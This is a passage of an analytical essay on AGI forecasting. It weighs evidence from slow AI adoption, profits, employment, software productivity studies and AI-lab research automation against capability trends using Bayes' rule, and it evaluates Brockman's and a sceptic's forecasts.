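Slow adoption is evidence against capability when people would have adopted a capable system quickly, but not otherwise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* therefore goes too far when it says that slow adoption by institutions "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted".

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can do a certain kind of work well, then learns that hardly anyone uses it for that work. In hospitals, where licensing, insurance and payment rules slow all adoption, they might expect such low use 90% of the time if the AI was good and 98% of the time if it wasn't. Their estimate should fall only to about 48%. In software companies, which have few such barriers, they might expect it 20% of the time if the AI was good and 95% of the time if it wasn't, so their estimate should fall to about 17%. The four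 percentages for expected low use are guesses, but low use would still be weaker evidence in hospitals if they were somewhat off.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that adoption follows capability more quickly in some fields than in others. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical AI that matched human diagnosis in research often needed another three to five years for approval, integration and training. A failure of AI to help programmers would therefore be much stronger evidence against its capability than the continued hiring of radiologists is.

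Fast adoption is evidence of a system's capability only if people would have rejected a system that worked badly. They don't always do this. For example, American clinics used software to analyze most mammograms for years without finding more cancer as a result.

### Firms, profits and young workers

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026 (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026). Each firm counts equally, so a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that runs thousands of agents. If the share keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of firms will use AI in early 2031. If adoption follows an S-curve, with the odds that a firm uses AI growing at a constant rate, the share will reach half around the end of 2029.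 A large improvement in the models would barely change the share in either case, because firms that already use AI are already counted.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as a year earlier, even though the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. The profit answers are the companies' own estimates. The 37% also counts effects of any size, so it would not change if a company's gain grew from 1% of profit to 10%.

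Profit is also a poor measure of what a tool can do. If every law firm uses AI to halve the cost of drafting contracts and they compete by cutting fees, clients benefit and the firms earn no more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in parts of law and science, AI makes people more productive, but each side uses the extra productivity to outdo the other and society gains little.

The AI companies' revenue is a better sign that customers find the models useful, since they keep paying. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Together that is about $135 billion, or little more than 0.1% of a world economy of over $100 trillion. These revenue figures don't show whether customers saved more than they spent,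 or whether the AI replaced any work. Competition could also keep prices far below the value of the work, as it does for electricity.

Employment data come closest to measuring whether AI is replacing workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This need not mean that any jobs disappeared, because the gap would also be 19% if employment in the exposed jobs stayed at 100 while the peers' rose from 100 to 123.

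AI could have caused the gap by doing the simple, well-documented tasks that companies used to give to beginners. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies, which have many of the exposed jobs, cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Comparing junior with senior staff in the same firm helps to rule out these other explanations, but not completely, because a firm short of money often stops hiring beginners first.

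Employers may also be holding off on hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. The gap would then reflect their forecasts. Using the gap as evidence for an AGI forecast would be circular, since employers may have got their expectations from the same company leaders whose claims the forecaster is trying to check.

### From code to finished software

Software has few barriers to adoption and leaves detailed records, so researchers can follow AI's effect from a single task to a finished product.

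In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Sarma and colleagues report that the developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Evidently, people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

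In February 2026, METR reported results from a follow-up trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. But because the tools had become more popular, many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the work where AI helps most.

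Counts of output show larger effects. He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a shared program, rose to 2.09 times its baseline. That could mean twice as much useful work, the same work in smaller pieces, or more changes that somebody later has to fix, and the count alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

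A bottleneck could explain most of that drop. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of producing a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing and reviewing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77% of the time it used to. The team can then produce 30% more releases, which is what the researchers found. Even if the coding took no time at all, the increase would be 56%. This is only one possible explanation, because the 36% is chosen to fit the result and the 2.8 comes from the top of a range ("as much as 180%"). Another is that much of the extra code has little value.

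The kind of bottleneck matters to a forecaster. Testing, reviewing and choosing features are cognitive work, and AGI would by definition do most of it. If these steps hold releases back, either current systems can't do them well enough or programmers don't yet trust them to. Downloads, by contrast, are limited by the time people have for new apps, however good the AI is.

Tests on whole paid jobs don't depend on adoption, because the researchers give the work to the AI themselves. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production. The projects had taken freelancers an average of nearly 29 hours each. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, though leading models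 were already scoring very well on programming benchmarks.

Licences and company policies can't explain that result, so it was much stronger evidence of weak capability in 2025 than any adoption survey. But models have since improved so much on other tests that the launch score is no longer a reasonable estimate of what they can do.

### Inside the AI laboratories

If AI can speed up skilled work anywhere, it should do so first at the companies that build it, because their staff know the tools best and get new models before the public does. The AI Futures Project argues that slow diffusion is much less of a concern there. Its forecast depends on this argument, because it expects AI to improve AI research long before it changes hospitals or factories. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself in this way.

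Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

| Claim | Who measured it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic (self-reported) | How much of the programmers' work this replaced |
| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic (self-reported), using its own models as raters | Whether the research went any faster |
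| Anthropic's pace of progress had not doubled for a sustained period | Anthropic (self-reported) | Whether there was a smaller speed-up |
| OpenAI had an "automated research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI (self-reported) | How often people had to step in |
| Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks | METR, from Anthropic's internal data | How much of this AI caused, and whether it extends to other work |

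Both companies have reasons to make their models look powerful, and METR's trial showed that even people with nothing to sell can misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic's report that its pace hasn't doubled is more believable than its other figures because it goes against the company's interest in impressing customers and investors.

The 26% figure is consistent with the pace of research not having doubled. Suppose Claude did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest as before. The research would take 74% of the time, so it would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. People also supervise the part Claude leads, so the real gain is probably smaller. Even 1.35 is near the bottom of METR's plausible range, which started at 1.3.

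OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's agents succeeded on about 35% of tasks of that length in the autumn. If the two figures cover the same tasks, the agents completed fewer than 18% of them without help. Such a system is a useful research assistant, but it would fall far short of the restated version of Greg Brockman's forecast, which allows no help during a task.

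Whether faster research leads to ever faster progress depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 50% faster than the one before. If each generation also requires 20% more work than the last, the next one takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 9.6 months, and the one after that takes 7.7, so progress keeps speeding up by itself. If each requires 80% more work, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping more each time.

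So a rising share of AI-written code or AI-led research can't show that the feedback sustains itself. Showing that requires measuring how long equal improvements take and separating AI's contribution from the effect of buying more chips. If Claude came to lead 90% of Anthropic's research, simple arithmetic would suggest that the work would go ten times as fast. If the pace then didn't even double, either the ratings were wrong, the remaining problems had become much harder, or researchers were waiting for computing power to run their experiments, since resistance to new technology would be an unlikely explanation at a company that develops AI.

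## Combining the evidence into a probability

AI's fast progress on well-defined tasks makes AGI by 2036 more likely, while its slow spread through the economy makes it somewhat less likely. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far each piece of evidence should move the starting probability. Forecasters who still disagree can then see which number they disagree about.

### Updating in odds form

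Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. With odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. With prior odds of 1 to 4, evidence that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

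To estimate a likelihood ratio, a forecaster can imagine 100 futures in which AGI arrives by the end of 2036 and 100 in which it doesn't, then guess how many of each would contain the evidence. The forecaster needs both guesses because a lot of evidence that fits a future with AGI fits one without it just as well.

In informal polls at Anthropic, for example, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These polls may be only weak evidence of AGI, because such estimates can be quite unreliable, as METR (2026) found in its trials with software developers. Enthusiastic staff might give such answers in 60 of 100 futures with AGI and 50 of 100 without, a ratio of only 1.2. METR also gave the polls little weight, Infobae reports,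 partly because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

If a forecaster already expected a piece of evidence, it can't move their estimate much. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The commentator thezvi made only minor changes to his views in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, because he had thought this was obviously happening. He reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

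After seeing evidence, a forecaster's probability can't exceed their prior probability divided by how likely they had thought the evidence was. If they gave AGI an 18% chance and thought METR's result 90% likely, the result can raise their probability of AGI to at most 20%. If they had thought the result 25% likely, the limit would be 72%.

### An illustrative calculation

The example claim is that AGI will exist, at least inside a laboratory, by the end of 2036. We start from two base rates for the ten years from 2027. Davidson's central assumption about how hard AGI looked in 1956 gives 2.6%, and Laplace's rule gives 12%. The likelihood ratios are guesses, so the results illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

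For capability trends, suppose that progress as fast as we have seen would occur in 80 of 100 futures with AGI by 2036 and in 20 of 100 without it, which gives a ratio of 4. A much higher ratio is hard to justify, because AI could master work that a computer can check and then stall on everything else, and in 2026 that future would look the same as one that leads to AGI. The measurements are also uncertain, since the intervals around recent time horizons are wide and horizons on real work seem to be far shorter. METR cautions that the index behind its finding at Anthropic may exaggerate the gain, and that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

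Suppose the small effects of AI on profits, output and jobs so far would occur in 40 of 100 futures with AGI and 80 of 100 without it. The likelihood ratio for slow deployment is then 1/2.

| Step | Starting from 2.6% | Starting from 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 10 to 369 | 10 to 71 |
| Multiply by 4 for capability trends | 40 to 369, or 10% | 40 to 71, or 36% |
| Multiply by 1/2 for slow deployment | 20 to 369, or 5% | 20 to 71, or 22% |

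Taking the deployment evidence first would give the same final probabilities. A forecaster who gives the starting points equal weight would begin at 7.5% and end at 14%.

The next table changes one ratio at a time and leaves the other as it was.

| Ratio changed | Values tried | Result from 2.6% | Result from 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 and 1/2 | 5% | 22% |
| Capability trends | 1.5 to 20 | 2% to 21% | 10% to 58% |
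| Slow deployment | 1/4 to 1 | 3% to 10% | 12% to 36% |

The capability ratio affects the final probability most. Its highest value here is 13 times its lowest, while the two starting points differ by a factor of about five in odds and the deployment ratios by a factor of four. The range is wide because nobody has seen the period before AGI, so nobody can say how often progress like this leads to it. A ratio of 1.5 suits someone who thinks benchmarks would have risen this fast in most futures, with or without AGI, while a ratio of 20 suits someone who thinks they would have done so in 80 of 100 futures with AGI and only 4 of 100 without.

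Taking the lowest value for every input gives 1%, and taking the highest gives 74%, so the method can't settle the argument, but it does narrow it. If two people both start from 12% and use 1/2 for deployment, but end at 10% and 58%, they disagree only about how often AI would get this good at checkable tasks and still fall short of AGI ten years later.

### Common errors

The base rate already includes seventy years without AGI, so a forecaster who lowers it again because seventy years of predictions failed is counting the same fact twice. Predictions of AGI by 2000 were wrong because AGI didn't arrive. If a forecaster starts from Laplace's 12% and multiplies the odds by 1/3 for the failed predictions, the estimate falls to 4.5%, although the only new information is that some people expected AGI to arrive. The failed predictions do justify giving little weight to a new prediction, which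 means using a likelihood ratio close to 1 for it.

A similar mistake, counting the same evidence more than once, inflates the estimate. Suppose a forecaster uses a ratio of 4 for benchmark trends, 3 because surveyed researchers have moved their dates earlier, and another 3 because Metaculus users expect AGI in the early 2030s. These multiply to 36, which raises 2.6% to 49% and 12% to 84%. But if the researchers and the Metaculus users changed their minds because of the same benchmarks, their forecasts add almost nothing, and the right answers stay near 10% and 36%. Each new ratio should measure how surprising the evidence is to someone who already knows the rest.

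Sarma and colleagues rate the shift to earlier dates as a highly robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. This warning is a good reason to give the shift less weight than their rating suggests.

METR's November study also overlaps with the capability trend. The trend already includes the public models the study covers, so a forecaster should count only what the study adds, mainly the results from unreleased models. Those results matter because, as thezvi points out, someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

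Forecasters also go wrong by applying evidence about deployment to a claim about capability. The ratio of 1/2 in the example is fair only if much of the evidence comes from fields with few barriers to adoption, such as software. Slow adoption in hospitals, where the barriers are high, might justify a ratio of 0.9, which would make the final results 9% and 34%. The reverse mistake is to turn a probability that AGI will exist in 2036 into a forecast of unemployment in 2036. If AGI first worked in a laboratory in December 2036, it would have put almost nobody out of work by the end of that year.

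The last error is changing the definition of AGI partway through, which the worked example does slightly. Davidson's base rates are for a stricter kind of AGI than one that does most economically valuable cognitive work, so both starting points are somewhat low. The difference between definitions can be large. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system better than people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

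### Brockman's forecast

Greg Brockman's forecast, as restated in the opening section, gives a 90% chance that one general-purpose model will pass a test of 1,000 computer tasks by the end of April 2028. The base-rate formula gives a 0.5% or 2.7% chance that AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2028, a slightly longer period than his forecast allows. To get from those figures to 90%, he would need evidence that is about 1,660 or 320 times, respectively, as probable if he is right as if he is wrong.

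That comparison is too harsh, because Brockman's list of office tasks is easier than Davidson's AGI. But even someone who started at 20% would need a ratio of 36.

Brockman's own evidence is much weaker than that. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying that new releases took AI from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. He also told Kantrowitz about a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and got a solution from OpenAI's model in 12 hours. So many people use the models that OpenAI would probably have a story like this whether AGI was two years away or twenty, so the story's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The jump to 80% would count for more if it came from a measurement. OpenAI did measure its agents in the autumn, and they succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, though those tasks may be harder than the ones Brockman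 had in mind.

The MIT study by Mertens and colleagues is a better guide, because its tasks come from across the economy. If the odds of success on its hour-and-a-half tasks kept growing at the rate the study found, the average success rate would reach about 86% in spring 2028. That would probably not be enough, because the restated forecast requires a high minimum success rate on nearly every task. The newest models may be ahead of this trend, since they came out after the study's data end.

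Todd's rule of thumb allows company leaders up to three times as long as they promise, so Brockman's two years would become a range from spring 2028 to spring 2032. Todd didn't derive the rule from promises that far ahead, but it fits the other evidence. A probability of 5% to 25% for the restated forecast is much easier to defend than 90%.

### The forecast of no AGI by 2030

In April 2025 a sceptic posted the opposite forecast online, predicting that on 1 January 2030 there will be no AGI and it still won't be imminent. The post includes an exact date but no probability, no definition of AGI and no test of "imminent".

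The calculations support the main part of this forecast. The base-rate formula gives a 0.8% or 4% chance of AGI from 2027 to 2029, and the ratios from the worked example raise these to 1.6% and 7.8%. Using the highest value for every input gives 46%, so the chance of AGI before 2030 is below 50% on every set of numbers tried here.

In October 2025 the author put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, which is harder to defend. Reaching that figure from the base rates for 2027 to 2032 would take evidence at least 16 to 84 times as probable without AGI as with it. The later post also used a stricter definition, under which AGI must be as reliable as a person and learn from as few examples. This can justify a lower number, but it also means the two forecasts may not conflict. A model could pass Brockman's test in 2028 and still need thousands of examples to learn something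 a person learns from one.

Some of the post's evidence has held up better than the rest. Its most direct evidence about capability, which no longer holds, was that leading models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. One reader replied that the scores might soon jump, as they had on other tests. Sarma and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% by February 2026.

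Sceptics of near-term AGI have also cited financial markets. If investors expected AGI within five years, they would presumably pay more for shares in the companies that stood to gain. Interest rates should rise too, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The argument about shares has weakened. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's stock market debut, planned for November 2026, could be the biggest ever. But share prices are only indirect evidence of capability, because they reflect what investors believe, and investors see the same benchmark results as everyone else. A sceptic who calls today's AI valuations a bubble also can't rely on the market's judgement when it supports scepticism.

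The post's claim that AI had little clear effect on productivity still holds for whole economies, and Todd agrees that no large effects have appeared. The claim is now weaker for individual workers. METR's first trial found that AI slowed software developers down, but its later estimates suggest a speed-up. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. Such trials of individual tasks are much better evidence about capability than national productivity figures.

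The post also argued that AI couldn't yet replace human translators. People still earn a living as translators, so in that sense the claim is still true. But it combines a claim about the quality of machine translation with a claim about what clients will pay for, much as Hinton's advice about radiologists did. Few translators need a licence, so their continued employment is better evidence about capability than radiologists' is. A blind comparison of human and machine translations of the same contracts would be better evidence than either.

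The post called progress on self-driving cars dismal, and this is the part of its evidence that has changed most in the real world. Waymo now operates in 15 cities, although its cars still need remote help and are off the freeways again. Progress in driving is evidence of capability mainly for unsupervised work where mistakes have serious consequences. It is much weaker evidence for office tasks like those in Brockman's forecast.

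Productivity and translators' jobs are also both evidence of slow adoption, so giving each a ratio of 1/2 and multiplying them would count much of the same evidence twice. The post's conclusion is therefore better supported than the reasons it gives would suggest. Most of its support comes from the base rate and from weaknesses that the post mentions only briefly or not at all, such as models' lack of lasting memory and their poor results on long, messy tasks.

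### Observations that would change the estimate

If an event would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it. Suppose a forecaster expects some milestone by the end of 2027 in 60 of 100 futures with AGI by 2036 and in 20 of 100 without. If AI reaches the milestone, the ratio is 60/20, or 3, and the worked example's 5% and 22% rise to 14% and 46%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/80, or 1/2, and they fall to 2.6% and 12%, their starting values. Writing down both numbers in advance makes it harder to explain away a missed milestone.

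Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for revising forecasts that put AGI far off: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They add that more automation may only keep research going at its present pace, so the table below pairs the second trigger with a measure of pace. They also think spending on computing will soon allow a useful test of whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more improve on unfamiliar problems as well as familiar ones. The largest runs in early 2026 cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

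METR has devised a measure that is harder to inflate with easy tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model faster, in which people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

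In the table, "up" means that AGI by 2036 becomes more likely. The dates and most of the thresholds are judgement calls.

| Observation | Threshold | Date | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long software projects (RAND trigger) | AI completes, without help, half of a set of real projects that take a skilled person at least 80 hours, with people judging the results | End of 2027 | Up | Trigger from Sarma and colleagues; METR could run the test |
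| Automation of AI research (RAND trigger) | More than 50% automated, with capability growing at least twice as fast as before October 2025 for another full year | End of 2028 | Up | Trigger from Sarma and colleagues; outside reviews of company data |
| Expenditure horizon | $33,000, ten times the best early result | End of 2027 | Up | METR's measure, in The Decoder |
| 80% time horizon on real tasks at OpenAI, now about 16 minutes | Three hours or more, as doubling every four months would give | End of 2027 | Up | Company data, as adjusted by Naam |
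| The same time horizon | Still under one hour | End of 2027 | Down | As above |
| Training runs of $10 billion or more | Better scores in mathematics and code, but a gain of under 5 percentage points on private tests of unfamiliar problems | End of 2028 | Down | Question from Sarma and colleagues; private benchmarks |
| Storing long-term memories | Still 0 out of 10 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues | End of 2027 | Down | A repeat of that test |
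| Office tasks of about an hour and a half | Average success still below 80% | April 2028 | Down, and strongly against Brockman | A repeat of the MIT study |
| Waymo's stops for remote help, now 4.9 per 1,000 miles | Fewer than one per 1,000 miles | End of 2027 | Slightly up, for unsupervised work | California's regulatory filings |
| American labour productivity | Growth above 4% a year for two years running | End of 2029 | Up for societal effect, only slightly for capability | Official statistics |
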